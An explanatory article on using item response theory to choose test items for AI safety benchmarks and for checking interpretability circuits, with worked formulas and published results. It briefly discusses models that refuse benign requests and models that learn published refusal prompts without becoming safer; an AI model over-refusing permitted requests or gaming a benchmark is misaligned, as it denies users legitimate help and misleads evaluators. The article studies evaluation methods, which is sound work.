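# Using item response theory to build test sets for interpretability and safety evaluations

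## Test items, counterfactual pairs and mechanistic claims

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analysing tests. Given a record of which questions each test-taker answered correctly, an IRT model estimates how hard each question is, how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and how able each test-taker is. Psychometricians developed the theory for human examinations, and standardised tests such as the Graduate Record Examination rely on it. Since about 2016, machine learning researchers have fitted IRT models to the answers of AI systems, at first to analyse datasets and leaderboards, and more recently to shorten benchmarks.

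In AI safety, the same estimates could help measure how safely a language model behaves. They could also help check an explanation of how a neural network arrives at its answers, because that requires test cases, just as an exam does.

### The response matrix

An evaluation set consists of items. An item is one scored test case, such as a question, a prompt or a pair of prompts, together with a rule that decides whether a response passes. Whatever takes the test is a respondent. Usually that means a language model, though a proposed explanation of a model can play the part too. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, give each respondent a row and each item a column, and the result is a response matrix. Here is a small invented one:

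| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

A benchmark score is normally the average of a row, and A and B have the same average. The averages don't show that B fails item 3, which the other three respondents pass, or that B alone passes item 6. These results could be due to luck, an error in the answer key, or a real difference between A and B.

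Averaging also gives every item the same weight. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that IRT does not. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items that differ in how well they separate strong respondents from weak ones. The paper presents this partly as a warning, since a reader who mistakes an IRT ability estimate for an accuracy, or the reverse, will misread the result.

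Items 1 and 2 are a separate problem. All four respondents pass them, so they raise every score without helping to distinguish the respondents. Without them, the averages would range from 25% to 75% instead of from 50% to 83%, and the ranking would be the same with two thirds as many items.

### What a safety benchmark scores

On a safety benchmark, an item is typically a single prompt, and a pass is whichever response the benchmark's makers count as safe. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) assembled a response matrix from eight such benchmarks, with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. Five of the eight contain harmful requests, which a model generally passes by refusing. OR-Bench-Hard contains benign requests that look harmful, which a model passes by answering. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers, and Health-ORSC covers what the study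 calls contextual harm. The meaning of "safe" therefore varies across the matrix, and a model that refused everything would score very well on the five benchmarks of harmful requests and zero on OR-Bench-Hard.

Depending on the benchmark, a string match, a trained classifier or a second language model scores each response. All of these methods make mistakes, so a 1 in the matrix can be wrong. "Ability" has roughly its everyday meaning on a capability benchmark, but on a safety benchmark it means a tendency to give the response scored as safe.

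### A mechanistic claim about one sentence

A mechanistic claim is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute. The most familiar example concerns indirect object identification, the task of ending a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. A network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs this task. The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word position to another.

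They claim that 26 of the heads produce most of the behaviour, and that the main groups of these heads carry out a short procedure. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour.

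Such a claim has two halves, that these parts matter and that they do these particular jobs, and the second is much harder to establish. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Disabling a component can show that the output depends on it without settling what it does. It can even mislead about relevance, because the rest of the network reacts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the network's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. From that experiment alone, someone could have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

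### Counterfactual pairs and activation patching

Test cases for mechanistic claims are usually counterfactual pairs, which consist of an input and an edited version of it that differs in one chosen respect. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" flips the correct ending from "Mary" to "John" but leaves the store and the drink the same.

It is hard to edit an item in only one respect. Changing that one word alters both which name occurs twice and whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and a network could be using either. The same problem arises in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain themselves. It uses multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an authority favours a particular wrong option. The paired prompt is identical except that the authority favours a different wrong option. This edit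 also changes whether the authority agrees with the answer under examination, so the paper does not attribute the edit's effects to the identity of the option.

Activation patching is the standard way to put a counterfactual pair to use. A researcher runs the network on one member of the pair, saves its internal values (the "activations"), and then runs the other member with some of the saved values copied in. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied values carried something that matters for the task. The usual yardstick here is the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the share of the behaviour that a patch restores as

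recovery = (g_patched − g_edited) / (g_original − g_edited),

where g is the logit difference in each run, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose the original sentence gives 3.5, the edited one −3.5, and the edited one with patched values 2.1. The recovery is then 5.6 / 7, or 0.8.

With the right pairs, patching can determine what a component does. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and later repeats "John", replacing both Johns with Toms changes only the repeated name, while swapping the first two names changes only its position. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test on the heads that detect repetition. Patching in values from sentences with a different position produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the heads next in line. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.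 So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it was. Testing a thousand more sentences about Mary and John with the same structure would not have shown whether the heads pass on position or name.

### Faithfulness, and circuits as respondents

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names as the replacement values, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. The intact network had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of it, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%.

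Faithfulness has no agreed formula. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight versions from the wider literature on explaining models and concludes that "faithfulness" names an incompletely specified relation, so anyone who measures it has to supply the missing details. A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists completeness, whether the circuit captures every component that the network uses for the task, as a separate requirement. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which would suffice. An analysis that found only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half the mechanism.

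A response matrix for circuits needs a pass or a failure on each item, not an average. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a rule in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that would work. They replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, and check whether the circuit's answer equals the intact network's answer. Unlike in ordinary testing, the answer key is the network's own output, including its mistakes. If GPT-2 small wrongly ends a sentence with "John", a good explanation of GPT-2 small should predict "John". Each rival circuit is then a respondent and each counterfactual pair is an item, so the matrix has the standard form.

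### Items that every candidate passes

A test is saturated when nearly all current respondents score close to its maximum. Individual items can be useless for the same reason well before the whole test is saturated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues observe that many items in existing benchmark suites are passed or failed by nearly every model. Before fitting anything, they removed 188 of their 5,255 items because these either lacked valid answers or had the same verdict for every model. Near-unanimous items remain, so an item that 190 of 192 models pass stays in and takes as much compute to run as any other.

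Circuits have the same problem. Asiaee compared five circuits for the indirect-object task, ranging from 3 to 13 heads, and average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for all of them. Three heads may be enough for nearly all of the behavior, since Asiaee sees diminishing returns once the core name movers are included. It is also possible that ordinary sentences about shops and drinks don't require the other ten heads. We can't tell which explanation is right from an average over such sentences, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the circuit as an explanation.

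Part of the problem is the pass rule, which can determine whether a task is saturated. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, which leaves almost no failures to observe. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. This figure is probably lower because any next word other than the right name counts as a miss, even if it isn't a name.

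The rest of the problem lies in the choice of sentences, and harder ones exist. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored inputs one at a time and found that the published circuit departs furthest from the network when the gift is a "kiss" or a "necklace". Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence that repeats Mary's name ("Mary had a good day"), so that both names occur twice. The network then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. The two findings concern different respondents, since the necklace sentences are hard for the circuit, while the sentences with two repeated names are hard for GPT-2 small itself, and a circuit passes those only if it also makes the network's mistakes.

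### The proposal, and how much of it anyone has tried

The proposal is to select test items by their measured properties instead of treating them as interchangeable. An evaluator collects a response matrix and estimates each item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of passing, and its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. The evaluator then keeps the items that best separate respondents in the range of interest. This method can only select from existing items. If all the rival circuits pass every sentence in the pool, the evaluator will see this in the estimates, but somebody will still have to write sentences that separate them.

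The method has a track record on capability benchmarks. The blog post that accompanies *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the main trials, including metabench, in which Kipnis and colleagues (2025) reduced six benchmarks with a total of 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number, and Fluid Benchmarking, in which Hofmann and colleagues (2025) chose each item based on the model's previous answers. Trials on safety benchmarks followed in 2026, with the study of 192 models and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. The latter covers six benchmarks with matrices of very uneven shape, such as 82 models by 5,694 items for AIR-Bench 2024 but only 29 models by 11,435 items for SafetyBench.

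Searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no trial of IRT on circuits, probes (small classifiers that read a variable off a network's internal values) or sparse autoencoders (which break those values down into more interpretable features). Applying IRT to mechanistic claims is therefore a proposal that combines methods that work elsewhere.

In related work, *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory* (2022) applies IRT to explanation, but uses it to choose examples that illustrate a model's behaviour and makes no claim about internal mechanism. The *measurement theory* page of Mechanistic Validity, an undated project site, explicitly recommends psychometrics to circuit researchers. The older tools it borrows include classical test theory, which splits an observed score into a true score and an error, and a table of correlations that shows whether different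 methods agree about the same circuit. These tools help with questions such as how much a figure like 87% would change with a new sample of prompts, but they do not determine which prompts were worth including.

Asiaee comes closest. The method lets an evaluator steer later tests towards suspected failures, then reweights the results so that the final figure still estimates the average over the original range of tests. It does not estimate the difficulty or discrimination of individual items. Adaptive selection also does not always reduce the number of samples needed. On a small image-recognition network, the adaptive version needed 131 samples to certify that a simplified model was at least 90% faithful, while plain random sampling needed 64. Steering was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that an explanation was good.

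## The item response model: difficulty, discrimination and information

Choosing items by difficulty and discrimination requires a model that connects those two quantities to the passes and failures in a response matrix. The two-parameter logistic model does this with one formula:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0.

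Plotting this probability against ability gives the item curve, which looks like a stretched S. It starts near 0 for very weak respondents, crosses one half at θ = b, and levels off near 1. A higher b moves the curve to the right, and a higher a makes it steeper. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* gives the slope at the crossing point as a/4. If a = 1, a respondent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one a unit below it passes 27% of the time. If a = 2, these figures are 88% and 12%. When a is close to 0, weak and strong respondents pass at nearly the same rate. A negative a means stronger respondents fail more often, which usually points to a fault in the item.

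The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers fix the scale by convention, usually by giving the calibration respondents an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that the estimates depend on which systems are in the group. A language model with an estimated ability of 1.2 in a group of small open models might have a negative estimate in a group of the newest models.

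Van der Linden illustrates the two-parameter model with a questionnaire measuring body height, in which 214 students agreed or disagreed with 32 statements such as "I bump my head quite often". The fitted difficulties place the statements along the height scale, so an estimated height shows which statements a person of that height would probably agree with. Difficulties fitted to a safety benchmark would similarly show which prompts a language model at a given θ has an even chance of handling safely. Van der Linden dropped one statement on which all but seven students gave the same answer. Its estimated difficulty was −4.62, with a standard error of 1.34. Near-unanimous items are hard to place on the scale because they have so few dissenting responses.

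### Versions with one, three and four parameters

The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination, normally 1, so that P = σ(θ − b). The item curves then have the same shape and never cross, so the items have the same order of difficulty for every respondent. The ability estimate depends only on how many items the respondent passed. The Rasch model suits small datasets, where a more flexible model would start to fit noise, as the psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in his 1983 article "Small N Justifies Rasch Model". It is less useful for choosing items, because it cannot show that one item separates respondents better than another.

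The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that a very weak respondent passes anyway:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c should be about 0.25, although van der Linden reports that estimates tend to be slightly lower. Adding c also slightly changes the meaning of b, because the chance of passing at θ = b is now halfway between c and 1, or 62.5% if c = 0.25. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider the guessing parameter suitable for classification tasks but not for video games, where an agent that acts at random scores poorly. For the same reason, it fits multiple-choice safety questions better than open-ended prompts. It would also matter for some circuit tests. If a circuit passes whenever it picks the same one of two names as the whole network, a circuit that chose at random would pass about half the time.

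A four-parameter model also allows the maximum pass rate to be below 1. It replaces 1 − c in the formula with d − c, where d is the pass rate of an extremely able respondent and 1 − d is the chance of a slip. Barton and Lord proposed it in 1981 to allow for careless mistakes, but it was never widely used. It may be more useful for AI evaluations than for school examinations. If an automated judge wrongly marks 3% of the safe responses to a prompt as unsafe, even a perfectly safe AI model will pass that prompt only 97% of the time, and an item response model without a slip parameter will count the other 3% as evidence of lower ability.

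The two-parameter model is the usual compromise when guessing is unlikely and there is enough data to estimate how items differ in discrimination. Van der Linden objects to using it on tests where people clearly guess, and would rather set the guessing parameter c to a plausible value above zero than leave it out.

### Origins

Lord's 1952 monograph had the structure of the two-parameter model, but used the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum introduced the three-parameter logistic model in 1968. Few people used any of them at first, partly because computers were too slow to fit them to long tests. In machine learning, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo cite item response work on classifiers from 2015 and 2016. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought the method to natural language processing in *Building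 an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They took 180 sentence pairs from a dataset in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nearly a thousand online workers labelled each pair, and the researchers used these labels to calibrate a scale, then placed a neural network on it.

### What the model assumes

All of these models assume that the items measure a single trait, that the chance of passing rises with that trait, and that responses to different items are independent among respondents of equal ability.

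The data of Lalor and colleagues did not satisfy the single-trait assumption. The responses pointed to three separate abilities, one for each correct label, so the researchers analysed the entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs separately. They also discarded pairs that didn't fit the model, keeping 124 of the 180. One discarded pair tested whether it follows from a description of a man on stilts in a colourful costume that he is performing, and its pass rate did not rise steadily with ability. They found no usable model for the entailment pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed. Averaging the 180 results would have hidden all of these problems. Models with several traits exist, and safety benchmarks may well need them.

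Local independence means that, among respondents with the same θ, passing one item does not change the probability of passing another. Passes can still be correlated across the whole matrix, because strong respondents pass more items overall. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, warns that items with a shared reading passage or prompt template can break this assumption. Researchers can test for this by checking whether pairs of items are still correlated after the model has accounted for ability. Counterfactual pairs are at risk because researchers often generate hundreds of them from one sentence template, and a hundred variations on a sentence about Mary, John and a shop could provide little more evidence than a handful.

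Evaluators can test these assumptions on a language model by giving it the same prompt many times. This does not work with people, who remember the question, but a model without memory between sessions can answer repeatedly, with some randomness in how it generates text. The pass rate directly estimates P for that model and item, and with 100 answers its standard error is at most 5 percentage points. If one model has a higher pass rate on some items and a second model has a higher rate on others, by margins too large for chance, then no single ability can explain the results, whatever the exact shape of the item curves.

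The evidence on how well AI systems meet the assumptions is mixed. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well because the data have the same form as human test data, not because AI systems resemble people. Jo and Wilson, in the *Position* paper on theories of capability, emphasise that language models make systematic mistakes that depend on phrasing, system prompts and sampling settings, whereas item response models assume random mistakes. Both can be true, because if a change of prompt format lowers one language model's pass rate on every item, the item response model may fit the results perfectly, with the change appearing as a drop in ability. An estimate of θ therefore applies to a language model in a particular set-up.

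### Item information

Item information is how much one response narrows the estimate of ability, at a given ability. Newsom (2025), in a university handout, gives the general formula as the square of the item curve's slope divided by P(1 − P). In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so the formula simplifies to

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The term P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the respondent has an even chance of passing, and it approaches 0 as the result becomes predictable. Because of local independence, the information from separate items adds up. The total is the reciprocal of the variance of the ability estimate, as *The Information Function* explains, which gives

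standard error of θ = 1 / √(sum of I(θ) over all items).

This standard error varies with ability, so the same benchmark can measure mediocre models precisely and the best ones hardly at all. Classical test theory, by contrast, normally gives one standard error for a whole population, a difference that dexterities' *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) takes from a well-known list by Embretson.

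A respondent at θ = 1 has a σ(4), or 98.2%, chance of passing an easy item with a = 1 and b = −3. The item's information at that ability is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018. The same respondent has a 50% chance of passing an item with a = 2 and b = 1, whose difficulty matches their ability. That item's information is 4 × 0.25, or 1.0, which is as much as about 57 of the easy items provide. Its higher discrimination accounts for a factor of 4, and its closer difficulty for a factor of about 14.

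A stronger respondent at θ = 2 passes the easy item 99.3% of the time, only about one percentage point more often than this respondent, so an evaluator would need a very large number of such items to tell the two apart. On the matched item, the stronger respondent's pass rate is 88%, compared with 50% for this one.

For a standard error of 0.2, a test needs 25 units of information. At θ = 1, that means 25 of the matched items or about 1,400 of the easy ones. The comparison depends heavily on who is taking the test, however:

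| Item | Information at θ = −3 | at θ = −1 | at θ = 1 | at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −3 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.071 |

For a weak respondent at θ = −3, the easy item gives by far the most information of the three. The item with a = 2 is very informative near θ = 1, but two units away in either direction it gives less information than the item of equal difficulty with a = 1. High discrimination concentrates information in a narrow band, which helps only if the evaluator roughly knows the respondents' ability.

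Guessing reduces information because some passes don't reflect ability. Under Newsom's general formula, the matched item gives 1.0 unit of information at θ = 1 without guessing, 0.6 with a guessing parameter of 0.25, and a third of a unit with a guessing parameter of 0.5. A test whose pass rule has only two possible outcomes, such as a choice between "Mary" and "John", could therefore need three times as many items as a test whose pass rule is nearly impossible to satisfy by luck.

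These calculations treat a and b as known, but they are estimated from a limited set of respondents, so the uncertainty about θ is larger than the formula gives. Information also measures precision about whatever trait the items share, which may not be the trait the test is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark with problems scraped from the web, which could give a precise, well-behaved measurement of how much a model has memorised.

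Researchers also disagree about what the units of θ mean. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7 on every item in the Rasch model, but by e^a in the two-parameter model, which differs from item to item. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that only the Rasch model has a true interval scale, on which the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Van der Linden disagrees because replacing θ with any increasing function of it, and adjusting the formula to match, gives exactly the same probabilities, so the data give no basis for choosing one scale over another. On this view, only the order of respondents, their percentile ranks within a given group and their chances of passing each item have a fixed meaning.

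Van der Linden's argument seems right as far as the data go, but it makes little difference when choosing items. Changing the scale multiplies the information of every item at a given ability by the same factor, so the matched item still gives as much information as 57 easy ones. Statements such as "this model improved by half a unit" are less secure because they depend on the choice of scale.

### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

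Suppose a test has four items, all with difficulty b = 0. Two have discrimination a = 2 and two have a = 0.5. One respondent passes only the two items with a = 2, another passes only the two with a = 0.5, and both score 50%. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed, which is 4 out of 5 for the first respondent and 1 out of 5 for the second. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability θ at which the expected weighted score equals the actual one, about 0.86 for the first respondent and −0.86 for the second.

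The reason is that a failure on a flat item is unsurprising even for a strong respondent, while a failure on a steep item is good evidence of low ability. But with only four items, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.93, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

When respondents answer the same items, the one- and two-parameter models give no extra credit for hard items, although IRT is often described as doing so. The Rasch model gives respondents A and B in the earlier response matrix the same ability, because B's surprising failure on item 3 and surprising success on item 6 cancel out. The two-parameter model gives B the higher ability only if item 6 has higher discrimination than item 3. In the three-parameter model, difficulty does affect the weights, and this tends to lower B's ability relative to A's, since a pass on a very hard item may be a lucky guess.

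Difficulty matters more when respondents take different items, or when a reader wants to know whether a high score is impressive. Lalor and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network for processing text, on their calibrated sentence pairs. On the easier entailment pairs, its accuracy was 96.5%, but its estimated ability was −0.133, slightly below the average human worker's, because people also found these pairs easy. On the easier contradiction pairs, its accuracy was 87.9%, but its estimated ability was 1.539, higher than that of about 94% of the workers. On harder contradiction pairs, its estimated ability was 1.777, and its accuracy fell to 78.9% mainly because the items were harder.

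### Whether ability is the right thing to measure

One objection to reporting θ instead of accuracy is that θ depends on a statistical model of what capability is, and that model could be wrong, whereas accuracy is simply the share of answers that are correct. A developer has some reason to complain if their model gets as many items right as a rival's but is ranked lower.

Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* that an evaluator who treats average accuracy as a measure of capability has also adopted a theory, if only implicitly. That theory is classical test theory, with every question equally informative. Stanford AIMS Lab makes a stronger version of the argument from a mathematical result. If the chance of passing depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, responses are locally independent, and the total score contains everything the responses can reveal about ability, then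 the Rasch model must hold. Anyone who reports only the average as a measure of ability is relying on something like that model, usually without checking whether it fits. The two-parameter model drops the requirement of equal discrimination and estimates each question's discrimination from the data.

This reply works against people who use accuracy as evidence of an underlying capability, but not against someone who just wants to know what share of a fixed set of requests a model handled correctly. We don't need a theory of ability to interpret that share, and if the set is a fair sample of what users will ask, it is a useful forecast of how often the model will handle their requests correctly.

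The case for θ is strongest when evaluators must compare results from different tests. Zhuang and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Position*, describe a hypothetical medical AI system that scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another. Interpreting the two scores together requires some measure of how hard the questions are. IRT can put both benchmarks on one scale if they share some items or if some of the same systems have taken both.

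Jo and Wilson tried both approaches on seven open language models and eight tasks. The rankings mostly agreed, though IRT separated some models that averages could not, and needed fewer questions. They recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and check whether their conclusions hold under another theory. That is a good reason for safety benchmarks to publish the average alongside θ. A regulator who asks how often a model complied with a particular set of harmful requests needs a percentage, which θ alone doesn't provide.

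## Saturated benchmarks, easy items and faulty items

Percentage scores are easy to interpret, but they stop distinguishing models once most are close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A saturated benchmark separates strong models poorly because the item curve flattens at high ability. Take a benchmark of 100 items, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. On average, a model at θ = 0 passes 50 items and a model at θ = 1 passes 73. A model at θ = 4 passes 98.2, and a model at θ = 5 passes 99.3. Both pairs have the same gap in ability, but the stronger two models are only about one item apart, which is less than the typical chance variation in that difference (about 1.6 items).

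### Causes of saturation

Models can score near the maximum because they really have the trait being measured. If every current model refuses every direct request for bomb-making instructions, a score of 100% is accurate, and the models do not differ on that narrow trait.

The items may also be too easy. A model might refuse a blunt request but comply when a user puts the same request inside a long story. Evaluators can check for this by writing harder items that measure the same trait.

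Lenient scoring has the same effect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes items in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench on which generic business advice passed because it included a cursory suggestion to consult a professional. Regrading a sample of the passes by hand would reveal the lenient scoring.

Finally, the items may have leaked into the training data. A model can learn to refuse a list of published prompts without becoming safer on other prompts. If so, its score should drop on unpublished items of the same kind.

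An item response model can't distinguish these four causes, because each makes the items look easy for the models in the matrix. The evaluator needs new items or new grading to identify the cause.

### Refusal datasets in HELM Safety

HELM Safety is a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety datasets, four of which contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the version available in June 2026. The mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four (Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) and 0.67 on the fourth, HarmBench.

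Two language models judged each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks, so a low pass mark does not explain the saturation. The judges could still be lenient. Stewart and colleagues also stress that saturation is relative to the 81 models in the pool, and that a saturated dataset may still measure weaker models well.

The mean pass rate can also hide saturation among the safest models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which uses much of the same data, found that 19 of 77 models scored at least 0.95 on HarmBench, so it is nearly saturated for about a quarter of the models too. No model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

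### Spreading out the top scores

One proposed remedy is to report ability, θ, which has no maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 0.95, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports abilities from 1.19 to 6.06 for those 67. According to the paper, models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ in ability by nearly five standard units.

The dataset has 1,000 items, so scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference far too large to be chance. But most of the stretching comes from the logistic scale. Converting the raw scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), produces a similar effect without IRT, giving 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. IRT also hardly changes the order of the models. The rank correlation between θ and the raw score is at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks in the study.

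The exact position of the top model depends on very few responses and on an assumption. The study estimates ability with a prior, which is a distribution assumed before seeing the model's answers. Here it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the slope of the resulting formula to zero gives

θ = sum of a(x − P(θ)) over all items,

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In other words, θ equals the number of failures that the fitted curves predict at that ability minus the number that occurred, with each failure weighted by the item's discrimination. If every item had a discrimination of 1, a model with one failure and θ = 6.06 would be at a point where the curves predict about seven failures. The prior holds the estimate down there. Without it, the estimate would be higher, and a model with no failures would have an infinite estimate.

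At least 87% of the models tested had an ability above 1.19, compared with the 12% expected under the prior. A difference of five "standard units" is therefore not five standard deviations of the tested models' abilities.

Rankings within the top group are weaker still. Suppose a model fails 3 in every 1,000 prompts of this kind. On a new set of 1,000 prompts, it would have at most one failure about 20% of the time and five or more about 18% of the time. A single mistake by a judge could also move the top model from one failure to two. The evidence is strong enough to separate the model with 43 failures from the model with 1, but not to rank the models with one, two and three failures. To rank the safest models, evaluators need items that those models fail more often.

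### The shortage of hard items

Capability benchmarks have the same shortage. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-parameter model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the items' parameters.

Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. If we ignore guessing and slips, a model at θ = 3 passes an item with a = 1 and b = 1 about 88% of the time, so even the hardest questions were fairly easy for the best models, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. Both are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

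Zhou and colleagues also measured the slope of each item curve at the ability of the best model. A steep slope means that a slightly better model would have a noticeably higher chance of passing, so the item can still be used to measure progress. The slopes were generally low. They were steepest for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, and lowest for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. However, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA also had low estimated maximum pass rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to vague or underspecified questions, so some of the apparent difficulty of these benchmarks may come from faulty items.

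Many items had unusually high guessing parameters, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of leaked answers. This evidence is weaker because several of the affected benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing is expected, and because the study included only four deliberately weak models. If all four pass an item, its answer may have leaked, or the item may just be easy.

Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of the strong models with a ranking based on human preferences. The rank agreement (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) rose from 0.24 with all the items to 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative items. These values correspond to seven models, with 13 of the 21 pairs in the same order in the first case and 20 in the second. The improvement is large, but seven models is a small sample. Choosing items by discrimination alone gave the strong models nearly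 identical scores, because those items mainly separated strong models from weak ones.

### Linking old and new benchmarks

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one normally breaks the record of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which treats a whole benchmark rather much like a single item:

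score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The score is a fraction rather than a pass or a failure.

Models tested on both benchmarks link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and one model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one. Its capability is then 2.20 units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and 0.85 units below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is 3.05 units harder. A second model that has taken only the new benchmark and scored 60% should score about 97% on the old one. In practice, the method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

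Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points on the index. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI separates similar models better within its range, but models pass through that range sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions, who can put them all near one difficulty or spread them out with fewer at each level.

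Linking doesn't recover information that a saturated benchmark never provided. The harder benchmarks separate the best models, so the current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

A single scale also hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The problem would probably be more serious for safety. Linking the four HELM refusal datasets is technically easy because the same models were tested on all of them, but Stewart and colleagues found that even HarmBench alone measures more than one trait.

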